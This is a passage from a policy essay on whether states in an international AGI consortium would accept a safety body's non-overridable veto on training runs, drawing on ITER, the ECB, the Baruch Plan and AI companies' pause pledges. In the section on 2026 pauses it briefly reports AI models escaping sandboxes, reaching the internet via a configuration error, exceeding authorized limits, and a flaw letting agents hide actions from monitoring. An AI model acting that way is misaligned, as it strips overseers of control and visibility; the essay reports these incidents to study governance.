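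A sealed record, released after a fixed number of years, would preserve the full argument for historians. It would do less to restrain ministers, who may have left office by then, and its release would come too late to stop the run. Its immediate value is that nobody could rewrite the reasons undetected after an accident. The project could guarantee this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the record on the day of the vote. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one word would change the code.

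If legislators with security clearance saw the full reasons, they could act at once, for example by threatening the project's budget. US presidents similarly report written findings on covert action to the intelligence committees in Congress. But a legislator who objects may be unable to tell voters why, and colleagues without clearance would have to take the objection on trust.

A further complication is that a consortium's members do not all share intelligence with each other. In Forethought's plan, only five of the nine founders already do so. If the case for an override rested on American intelligence about a rival, the Dutch or Korean parliament and the ministers casting those countries' votes might be unable to read it. The treaty could require governments to rely only on evidence that every voting member has seen, but the US would then have to choose between protecting a source and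 winning the vote.

Redaction lets more people read the reasons. The US secretary of defense has to send Congress the findings of the department's inspector general twice a year, and the public can read the reports within 60 days, with any material that could threaten national security removed. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this could be a useful model for an AGI project. But officials can also black out material that is only embarrassing. The safety body should at least control the redactions in its own statement, and a judge or a panel of legislators with security clearance should settle disputes.

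These methods work better together. The governments could announce only the override itself on the day of the vote, give cleared legislators in every member state the full statements of reasons before the run resumed, and release a redacted version within 60 days. If the halt had blocked publication of the model weights, the legislators would need more than a few days with the evidence, because publication can't be reversed.

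## Would funding states accept a veto they cannot override?

Override rules that require votes, waiting periods or published reasons all leave the final decision to governments. An absolute veto would give it to the safety body, so each state would have to decide before signing whether the project was still worth joining. That depends largely on what the state could do without the project, which would vary enormously among the members of an AGI consortium.

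### The largest funder's alternative

Forethought would give the US a majority of the votes because, without an international project, the US would most likely dominate AI anyway, through private companies or a national project. The US can therefore walk away from an international project.

The US would join for things it cannot easily get alone. Forethought mentions shared costs, foreign talent and priority access to scarce chips. Allies could also apply pressure by withholding chipmaking machines, supplying China instead, or closing their markets to American AI. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks they might work without being very credible because the US would give up little under the plan and would still control "the vast majority of what happens". The US would give up much more under an absolute veto, since it would no longer control whether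 the work continued.

Allies could get the US to accept a veto it cannot override by refusing to join without one, but only if the US believes them and expects to lose less from the veto than it gains from their joining. As an invented example, suppose the US values a joint project without a veto at 100 and its own national project at 80. If it believes the allies will stay out, it should accept any veto that lowers the joint project's value by less than 20. If it expects them to join anyway, because having no say over AGI would be worse for them, it can reject even a veto that lowers the value by 5, unless they offer something in return. If a rival is close behind, the expected loss from a long halt might rise to 40, and the US would then choose its national project over a joint one with a veto.

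The Intelsat talks did not meet the first condition. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, realized their technology was not good enough, and settled for the best deal they could get. Forethought thinks the US depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, so the allies should have more bargaining power this time.

The timing of the talks would matter too. If American leaders expected AI to be about as important as electricity, they might see a halt as a delay to an industrial project and readily concede a veto, but few people would be pressing them for one. If they expected AI to start improving itself rapidly, they would take the danger more seriously, but they would also fear losing more by stopping.

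### Who decides what is strategic

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that technical safety and strategy overlap, and gives the example of a model that makes forecasts for the government. Experts can test how often its predictions are misleading, but they have no special competence to judge how a rival will react to the US having such a model, which affects whether using it is wise.

Disputes over a halt would raise the same problem. Suppose the safety body finds that resuming a run carries a 2% chance of losing control of the model. A defense minister replies that stopping is more dangerous, because a rival will train a similar model within three months, with a 10% chance of losing control, and only finishing first would prevent that. The safety body can defend its 2% estimate, but it cannot check the three-month forecast, and security officials would regard that judgment as theirs.

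A 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites, distinguished estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it, because the decision involves value judgments. Governments could accept expert estimates and still insist on making the decision themselves. They could do this by setting a limit in advance, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe, and letting the safety body judge only whether a run exceeds it. They would then make the strategic choice once, without knowing which halts it would produce. But nobody has an established method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the safety body could move its estimate for a run above or below the limit through its choice of assumptions.

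Petropoulos and colleagues want national representatives on the top board because AI is becoming geopolitical. They would leave daily decisions to the staff and reserve high-stakes strategic matters for the representatives. Stopping the institution's largest training run would probably be a matter for the representatives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, compares fast AI development to a military campaign, which depends on the judgment of commanders in the field and cannot be managed by issuing regulations. He also doubts that the more idealistic international projects would suit the incentives of the people who now hold the power and the money. The comparison does not rule out a veto, because a safety body could use its own judgment as events unfolded, but officials who saw themselves as the commanders would resist one. Some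 governments might also refuse because voters could not remove the experts whose decisions bound them.

### What a state might gain

A state with 2% of the equity would give up very little by accepting an absolute veto. It could never override a halt alone, and under some voting rules the US could do so without it. If appointments were fair, the veto would move the decision from the US to a body the US did not control. Smaller funders would therefore gain most, and they would have reason to make the veto a condition of joining.

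The US might have its own reasons to accept such a veto. A president who distrusted possible successors could want a veto that bound them too. Forethought expects some of the best American researchers to be reluctant to work for a government project, and they might be more willing to join one that experts could stop. A rival government might also feel less pressure to hurry if it believed that the project would obey a veto, though it would want proof.

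States could instead keep the power to stop the work among themselves. Bostrom describes a system in which several countries hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to the data centers, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine states and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the work by withholding their messages. Bostrom intends this as protection for foreign investors if the US tried to seize an AI company. Governments would probably accept it more readily than an expert veto, but one worried state could not stop the work alone.

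### ITER and the French regulator

Rival powers accepted a safety veto at ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States contribute to it, mostly by supplying parts. Article 14 of their 2006 agreement requires the project to observe the host state's laws on nuclear safety and licensing. The international organization that runs ITER is the legal operator of a French nuclear installation, and the members have no vote on whether it gets its permits.

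In 2013, the French regulator set several "hold points" for ITER, at which work must stop until the regulator gives approval. One comes before assembly of the reactor's core, a ring-shaped vacuum vessel made of nine steel sectors. Perrier, ITER's head of safety, explained in *Tokamak assembly hold point* (2022) that this hold point barred the project from welding the first two sectors together, a step considered irreversible. ITER applied for approval on 1 February 2021, and the regulator had a year to decide.

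ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, refused ITER's request to start assembling the tokamak inside the cryostat a week before the deadline. *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022), its letter to ITER's director-general, gives the reasons. ITER expected more neutrons over the reactor's life than the maximum its design had to allow for, and its radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe. The radiation shielding was unfinished, and its weight affected whether the building could support the machine. ITER's model of the structure also left out known faults, including places where the concrete base had come away from its earthquake bearings. The first two sectors of the vacuum vessel were the wrong shape at the edges where they were to be joined, so the planned welding might not work.

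In 2014 the regulator let ITER pour the concrete under the machine, on the understanding that the regulator would check the loads before heavy equipment went in. In 2022 it invoked that agreement and asked for a thorough design review, preferably with outside help, followed by a complete new application.

Other work continued. Perrier wrote in February 2022 that the refusal had not affected the schedule so far, and ITER lowered the first sector into the reactor pit that May. The project then ran into worse problems that had little to do with the regulator. In November, ITER announced cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which protect the magnets from heat. ITER's new director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, explained in World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* that the installed sector had to come out for repair. In its report for 2022, ASN criticized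 a lack of safety culture in the handling of some manufacturing faults.

The halt on welding lasted at least until the end of 2025, nearly four years after the refusal. By then three of the nine sectors were in the pit, and ITER planned to apply again in 2026, according to ASNR, as the regulator has been called since a merger in 2025. Work that did not need approval continued, and ITER had lowered a sixth sector by the end of July 2026, as World Nuclear News' *In pictures* shows.

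The delay and expense caused by the halt are hard to separate from those caused by the defects. When the project abandoned its 2016 schedule, the council of member states blamed the pandemic, manufacturing delays, assembly problems and poor quality, and did not mention the regulator in that explanation, according to ITER's annual report for 2023. NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade publication, counted the licensing negotiations among the causes of delay. Barabaschi said in October 2023 that ITER would have missed its 2025 target even without the defects, and the project now expects its first phase of operations in 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. The refusal may have saved money if it kept ITER from welding faulty sectors together. But ITER might not have been ready to weld before it found the cracks, since the second sector still needed months of preparation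 in early 2022.

We have to infer why the members complied. Defying the regulator would have meant running an illegal nuclear site on French soil, which France could have closed. ITER's own staff had identified the misshapen joints, so the members could not easily claim that the regulator had invented the problem. No rival was about to finish a machine that would make a late ITER worthless, and a reactor meant to produce 500 megawatts for 400 seconds had no military deadline.

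ITER also had a lawful way to ease the rules. It persuaded the regulator to consider the safety case in stages, because some of the evidence for the later phases would come only from running the earlier ones. ASN called this appropriate for an experimental project, but warned that ITER might build the machine and then fail to prove the later phases safe. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the regulator also agreed to exempt the vessel from pressure-equipment rules derived from fission reactors, while keeping its oversight of the vessel. Magnetic forces, not pressure, determine how strong ITER's vessel must be. States can more easily accept an expert body they cannot overrule if it will change an unsuitable rule when given a good argument.

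### The European Central Bank

Euro area members gave the European Central Bank more than a veto, because it sets monetary policy itself. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the bank to take instructions from governments, and governments undertake not to try to influence it. Changing that rule takes a treaty amendment that every EU state must ratify. The European Parliament and the Council can change some technical articles of the bank's statute by ordinary legislation, but not those that protect its independence. Governments still appoint the six members of the bank's executive board, for single terms of eight years, and ministers keep some powers over exchange-rate agreements.

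For France, giving up control to a common central bank was better than the alternative. In the 1980s, European countries that tied their currencies to the German mark largely had to follow the interest rates of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, where they had no vote. The French governor would have a vote at the ECB. A small founding state might similarly prefer being bound by a shared safety body to being bound by US decisions.

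Germany gave up the most to join the euro and received much of what it wanted in the design. The ECB's independence and its overriding goal of stable prices followed the Bundesbank's example. Having secured that mandate, Germany accepted equal votes despite being the largest member. When the euro began in 1999, the Bundesbank's president had one of the seventeen votes on interest rates, the same as Luxembourg's governor. The US might likewise accept a strong safety body that applied standards its own experts had largely written. But Germany also had broader political reasons to want a closer union, and an AGI project may not offer the US anything similar.

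Britain and Denmark negotiated the right to stay out of the euro, and both kept their own currencies. They could refuse the euro without losing their place in the EU or its single market. A founding state that refused the veto in an AGI consortium might have to give up the whole project, unless the treaty allowed partial membership.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world and inspect the rest. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan at the United Nations, insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. Such a veto would have worked like an override in a consortium, because the Soviet Union could have blocked its own punishment if the authority found it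 in violation.

The Soviet Union rejected the American plan. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, defended the veto and proposed banning and destroying existing atomic weapons first. Under the plan, the US would give up its bombs only in stages, as the controls took effect, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the US still had bombs. It could also expect to be outvoted in an authority where most members leaned toward the US. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

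Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report on which the Baruch Plan drew, later wrote that the punishment clause was almost certain to wreck any chance of Soviet agreement. He may have been right, but Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb program in August 1945, and his government also disliked the inspections and the order of the steps. The Soviet Union might have refused even a plan that kept its veto.

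### What separated acceptance from refusal

| | ITER | European Central Bank | Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | The host state's existing law | A new treaty that followed German practice | A new treaty on American terms |
| What the body would judge | Radiation, loads and welds | How to keep prices stable | Whether a state was building bombs |
| Military stakes | Low | Low | Very high |
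| A race under way | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Members complied | Most EU members joined | The Soviet Union refused |

A narrow, measurable task seems to make states more willing to give up control, but it cannot be enough on its own. The Soviet Union refused even though detecting a bomb program is at least as well defined a task as keeping prices stable. High stakes alone don't explain a refusal either, since interest rates affect every household and most EU governments gave up control of them.

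The Baruch case involved both military importance and a race, and the other two involved neither, so we cannot tell from these cases which matters more. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, helps a little. A member can demand a surprise inspection of another member's territory, and the treaty's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The US and Russia both accepted this rule, even though it applied to military sites. By then both had already agreed to destroy their chemical weapons, so neither was racing to build them. States may be able to accept a binding check on a military technology once they have stopped competing over it, but an AGI consortium would probably be asking for one while they were still competing.

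Relying on the host state's law would be harder for an AGI project than for ITER. France already had an experienced regulator, so ITER's seven members never had to negotiate over who would sit on it. They also had little reason to suspect France of delaying ITER for its own advantage. Forethought wants half of the consortium's data centers in the US, partly to make the project attractive to Washington. The US could accept an American regulator because Congress could change the law that governs it, but the other founders might see that regulator as a form of American control. Moving the main training site to Canada or the Netherlands would bring the project closer to the ITER model but remove one reason for the US to join.

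The US would have least to lose from an absolute veto over publishing the model weights. Publication would give rivals the model too, so blocking it would protect the American lead. The US would most strongly resist a veto over using a model internally for AI research, because it could lose its lead during a halt of a few months. Forethought thinks the ability to pause would be most valuable in those same months.

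## Would a veto without an override survive a crisis or a race?

A government that signs a treaty with an absolute veto gives up the right to overrule a halt but keeps most of its other powers. It can still push to change the treaty, withhold money, block or dismiss officials, do the work elsewhere, withdraw, or take control of the machines on its soil. Any of these can end a halt without a vote to overrule the safety body.

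### Ways around the veto

The most open way around the veto is to amend the treaty, much as the Tellico Dam's supporters got Congress to set the law aside. But national parliaments usually have to ratify treaty changes, which can take years. Amendment therefore suits governments that object to the veto itself better than those that want to restart a training run next week.

Members of a consortium could quietly disable a safety body by cutting off its funding, or by refusing to pay for the computing time it needs to test models. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science, by ending the office's funding, and left the law that created it in place. If budgets counted as ordinary decisions in Forethought's project, the US could defund the safety body alone. The treaty could make this harder by giving the safety body a fixed share of the project's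 spending, so that members couldn't cut its budget without cutting the whole project's.

Members can also disable a body by leaving its seats empty. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, needed three members to hear a case, and every state had to consent to each appointment. From 2017 the US blocked all new appointments, and in December 2019 the body fell below three members. After that, a state that lost a case could stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the body could no longer hear appeals.

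In an AGI consortium, blocking appointments to the body that holds the veto would end the veto only if work continues by default when seats are empty. If work stops by default, a government that wants to continue has a reason to fill the seats. Letting members serve until their successors arrive would help under either rule. Dismissing members is faster than waiting for their terms to end, unless the treaty counts dismissal as an override.

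A halt binds the project, but the members have laboratories of their own. If an American company trains the consortium's models under contract, its engineers know how to repeat a halted run, and a government could hire them to do it under another name. The treaty could extend the halt to any use of the model or the training method, but the other members would then need a way to detect violations.

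A state can withdraw on its own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events justify the decision. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal 89 days later. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear device in 2006. An AGI treaty should at least require a full new notice period after a suspension, and a member that leaves during a halt should lose its access to the weights.

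Finally, a government could take over the data centers. Under Forethought's plan, half of them would be in the US, and the US government might not need to seize them physically. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act lets a president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and control the distribution of essential supplies. She discusses using it to gather private computing power into an American project, and notes that experts dispute how far it reaches without approval from Congress or the courts. A president might also be able to use it to divert chips or a contractor from an international project.

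A government that wants to escape an absolute veto can seek to amend the treaty, cut the safety body's funding or leave the consortium, and it will take the easiest route. Suppose the treaty forbids overrides and requires 67% of the votes for an amendment, but lets 50% set the safety body's budget. A bloc with 52% can disable the veto by defunding the safety body, as soon as the money runs out. If any member can leave on three months' notice and take its data centers with it, a single large state can escape the veto in three months. The veto is therefore no stronger than the weakest of the rules for amendment, funding and exit, and drafters who copy those clauses from an ordinary treaty may undo the veto without noticing.

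The routes also differ in speed. A budget cut or an amendment would usually come too late to end a 90-day halt, but a dismissal or a seizure could end it in a day. The fast routes matter most in a sudden crisis, while a race lasting years would give governments time to use all of them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The closest AI example is Anthropic, which removed a rule it had imposed on itself. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the necessary safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without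 measures that kept the risks acceptable.

Anthropic's pledge included an exception from the start, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, and it would then make the case to the US government for regulation.

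Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and using that clause, because it rewrote the policy first. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In a close race with one careless competitor, neither condition holds, so the policy no longer requires Anthropic to wait. An April update clarified that the company remains free to pause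 whenever it sees fit, according to Anthropic's version log (2026).

The company argued mainly that risk depends on what every developer does. It said that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an unnamed executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

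In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, it had expected its thresholds to create agreement about when AI was dangerous, but the tests gave ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety. Third, some of the safeguards that the old policy implied for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The company cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

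A treaty among nine governments could supply the security help that a company lacks, but it could not make the tests less ambiguous, and the consortium would still have outside rivals. Williams and Freund also write that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing it could trigger a pause. The scientists who test a consortium's models would feel the same pressure if a positive result meant a halt that nobody could lift, and the veto could fail because nobody reported the danger.

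The amendment procedure was also easy. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. There is no waiting period, and Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between February and July. Most of the changes were small. An easy amendment rule also lets a company add checks quickly, as in April, when a change allowed the trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

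Anthropic replaced the pledge with duties to explain itself. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar dangers, the report must describe the competition and what the company did to encourage regulation, and both the board and the trust must approve the report. This resembles an override that requires extra votes and published reasons, but Anthropic writes the reasons and casts nearly all the votes.

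Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's change to its pause pledge but came to see it more favorably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it would break. But they also think the pledge made releasing an unsafe model more damaging to a company's reputation, and they worry that other developers will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic simply broke its word.

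### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop work later that year, during a race and without a law requiring it. In August, OpenAI paused training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a sealed test environment), according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The pause mostly affected reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to pretraining of the company's next model.

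| Halt | Who decided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | Anthropic | February to June |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for models nearing release | OpenAI | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days, to 1 October |
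| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Open-ended when reported |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* give the August dates. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* covers the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

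OpenAI's September pause shows how a company ends its own halt. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and ways to move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. Separately, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier review had found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A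 consortium with a safety veto would have had to satisfy its safety body before resuming the run.

No incident prompted Anthropic to delay training its latest model. Amodei said the company first wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23% of a 6- to 12-month lead over a Chinese one. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according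 to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the actual one. The company had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its share prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences, so the blogger accepts that there was some delay. But Anthropic kept launching products until ten days before it went public. Investors did not punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, though some of that may reflect index funds that had to buy the stock that day.

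All these halts are weak evidence about states, because each company that stopped work wanted to stop. A company can choose a halt it can afford and end it when it becomes too expensive. The halts are evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. But most lasted days or weeks, and a government that tolerates an 11-day halt it chose might still defy a six-month halt that someone else imposed.

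In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He would stop if he came to believe they couldn't. Yet he also wants a law that would let regulators block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The two positions are consistent if the law also binds his American rivals. He presumably objects more to stopping alone than to someone else having the power to stop him.

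It is less clear how strong a power he would accept. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin complained in October that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress seemed to set "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a company's models. A state negotiating over a consortium could likewise endorse a veto in principle while drafting conditions that the safety body could rarely meet.

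### The Bank Charter Act

Governments faced rules of this kind long before AI companies did. Britain's Bank Charter Act of 1844 limited the banknotes the Bank of England could issue. The Bank could back £14 million of notes with government debt and other securities, but had to hold gold or silver for every note beyond that. The Act set up no expert body to apply the limit and gave ministers no power to suspend it.

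In a panic, merchants and banks all wanted notes at once. As the Bank's reserve of unissued notes shrank, people feared it would have none left to lend and hurried to borrow. In October 1847 the prime minister and the chancellor wrote to the Bank recommending that it lend more, at an interest rate of at least 8%. If this broke the law, they would ask Parliament to protect the Bank from the consequences. Ministers sent similar letters in November 1857 and May 1866, each time with a minimum rate of 10%.

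The Bank exceeded the limit only in 1857, when it created £2 million of extra notes, less than half of which reached the public. Parliament passed an act to indemnify it. In 1847 and 1866 the letter itself calmed the panic, since people stopped rushing to get notes once they knew notes were available. The limit applied again after each crisis. Robert Peel, whose government passed the Act, had expected something like this. He wrote in 1844 that if a crisis came despite the law, men would probably come forward to take a grave responsibility.

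The rule survived because the breaches were narrow. The high interest rate discouraged anyone from borrowing longer than necessary, and the ministers who signed the letters had to answer to Parliament. But the Bank and its customers wanted the panic to end, whereas an AGI project's safety body would oppose the restart. The letters also calmed the panic, while a letter that let a project resume training would not slow a rival and might make it hurry.

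Parliament eventually put the exception into law. The Currency and Bank Notes Act of 1928 let the Treasury allow a larger issue at the Bank's request, for up to six months at a time and no more than two years in all without Parliament's consent. The Treasury had to tell Parliament at once.

### The EU's deficit limit

Euro area governments agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income, with fines for those that persistently failed. Germany had insisted on the rules, which the EU calls the Stability and Growth Pact. Germany and France both exceeded the limit in 2002 and were still over it in 2003, when the European Commission recommended moving them to the last step before fines.

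On 25 November 2003, the recommendations did not get enough votes from finance ministers to pass. The ministers instead put the procedures "in abeyance" in return for promises from the two governments, over the objections of the Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Spain. The pact did not provide for this. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the part of the ministers' conclusions that suspended the procedures. But the court also accepted that a recommendation could fail for lack of votes, so the judgment did not lead to fines. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules.

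Portugal had faced the same procedure a year earlier and cut its deficit below the limit, partly with one-off measures. The rule bound a small state but was suspended for the two largest, which is a discouraging precedent for an AGI consortium in which one member has most of the votes. Germany had largely written the rule and still helped to suspend it when it became inconvenient. This weakens the hope that the US would obey a strong safety body because American experts had written its standards.

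When the pandemic arrived, governments could lawfully use a general escape clause for severe downturns, which reforms in 2011 had added. The Commission proposed using it in March 2020, and ministers agreed within days. The clause had no fixed end date and stayed in force until the end of 2023. The Commission justified the last year largely by the effects of the war in Ukraine, an emergency ministers had not had in mind when they activated the clause.

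The limit did apply again, and in July 2024 the Council opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy, although governments had rewritten much of the rulebook a few months earlier. The formal clause ended more cleanly than the abeyance of 2003, but in 2020 every government needed to borrow at once, so none was asking for a favor that others would resent.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

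In the US, a race has already put pressure on a safety regulator. No new reactor can operate commercially without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the president cannot grant one in its place. In May 2025, President Trump signed several executive orders on nuclear power, including one that told the commission to rewrite its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That order listed artificial intelligence among the energy-intensive industries that nuclear power could supply. A companion order called for treating some AI data centers as critical defense facilities.

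The orders left the commission's legal power to refuse a licence in place, but the White House worked around it in two of the ways described above. One order directed the Energy Department to approve test reactors under its own authority, moving some of the work outside the commission's licensing. In June 2025 the White House also dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner whose term ran until 2029, in a short email that gave no cause. Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to existing law and long-standing precedent.

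Some of this was ordinary politics. Both parties had complained for years that licensing was slow, Congress had passed a law to speed it up in 2024, and a deadline for decisions need not make a reactor unsafe. Any harm would be hard to see, because a commissioner who approves a doubtful design after a colleague lost his job for resisting leaves the same paper record as one who found the design safe. The members of a consortium would also notice that demand for electricity, which AI had helped to raise, was enough to bring about these changes without a war or a financial panic.

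### Vetoes that held

These cases probably make abandonment look more common than it is, because people write more about broken rules than about ones that worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments accept 90 out of 100 halts and abandon the other ten. If historians write about 80% of the failures and 5% of the successes, a reader will find about eight failures and four or five successes, and will conclude that most vetoes collapse.

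The Bank Charter Act was suspended three times in the 70 years before the First World War, each time for weeks or months. In 1890, when Barings, one of London's largest banks, came close to failing, the government offered the Bank of England another suspension. The governor, William Lidderdale, turned it down, borrowed gold from France and Russia, and persuaded other banks to guarantee Barings' debts. The limit held in a crisis as dangerous as some of the earlier ones, though accounts of the Act's failures often leave this out. Anthropic's old policy also had a little-noticed success in May 2025, when the company activated the stricter safeguards the policy called for, although it was unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold.

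Counting every case has the opposite problem, because most safety decisions upset nobody powerful. Malcom and Li (2015) examined 88,290 reviews of federal projects under the Endangered Species Act, recorded over about seven years, and found no project that had been stopped or extensively altered because of a jeopardy finding. That record doesn't show whether agencies would obey an order to stop something they badly wanted, though it could be mistaken for perfect obedience. A safety body that avoids fights with its governments would produce the same record.

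The useful cases would be halts that a government strongly opposed and had some way to escape. ITER only partly qualifies, since its members had no military reason to hurry. AI has no such cases yet, because no one outside a company has ordered a frontier training run to stop and seen whether it did.

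## Does allowing an override make a halt more or less likely to hold?

If governments can override a halt, they will override some halts they would otherwise have tolerated. But they will also have less reason to abolish the veto, so it may still exist the next time the safety body needs it. Economists have studied this trade-off since the early 1990s, mostly for central banks, trade treaties and budget rules.

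### Why a strict central bank gives way

The political economist Susanne Lohmann published the best-known model in 1992. It starts with a government that wants to create jobs by letting prices rise faster than people expect. Firms and unions expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the jobs. The government does better if it hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but a strict banker does too little in a slump. *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness* (Eijffinger and Hoeberichts, 1998) describes the best amount of extra strictness in an earlier model as "positive but finite".

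Lohmann lets the government overrule the central banker, but only at a cost to itself, such as lost votes. After a shock hits the economy, the banker chooses a policy, and the government either accepts it or incurs the cost and imposes its own. *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique* (Geraats, 2007) gives a simple version in which the government's loss is half the square of the gap between the inflation it gets and the inflation it wants, so it overrules the banker only if the gap is wider than √(2C), where C is the cost of overruling.

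Suppose, with invented figures, that the banker always wants 2% inflation, while the government would choose 3% in an ordinary year and 7% in a slump.

| Cost of overruling | Gap the government tolerates | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in a slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3% | 7% |
| 2 | 2 points | 2% | 5% |
| 8 | 4 points | 2% | 3% |
| Infinite | Any | 2% | 2% |

If the cost of overruling is 2, the banker can ignore the government in an ordinary year. In a slump, the banker sets inflation at 5%, the lowest rate at which the government would gain nothing by overruling and imposing 7%. The government never overrules the banker, but its power to do so raises inflation in the slump by three points. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, describe the result as a bank that responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

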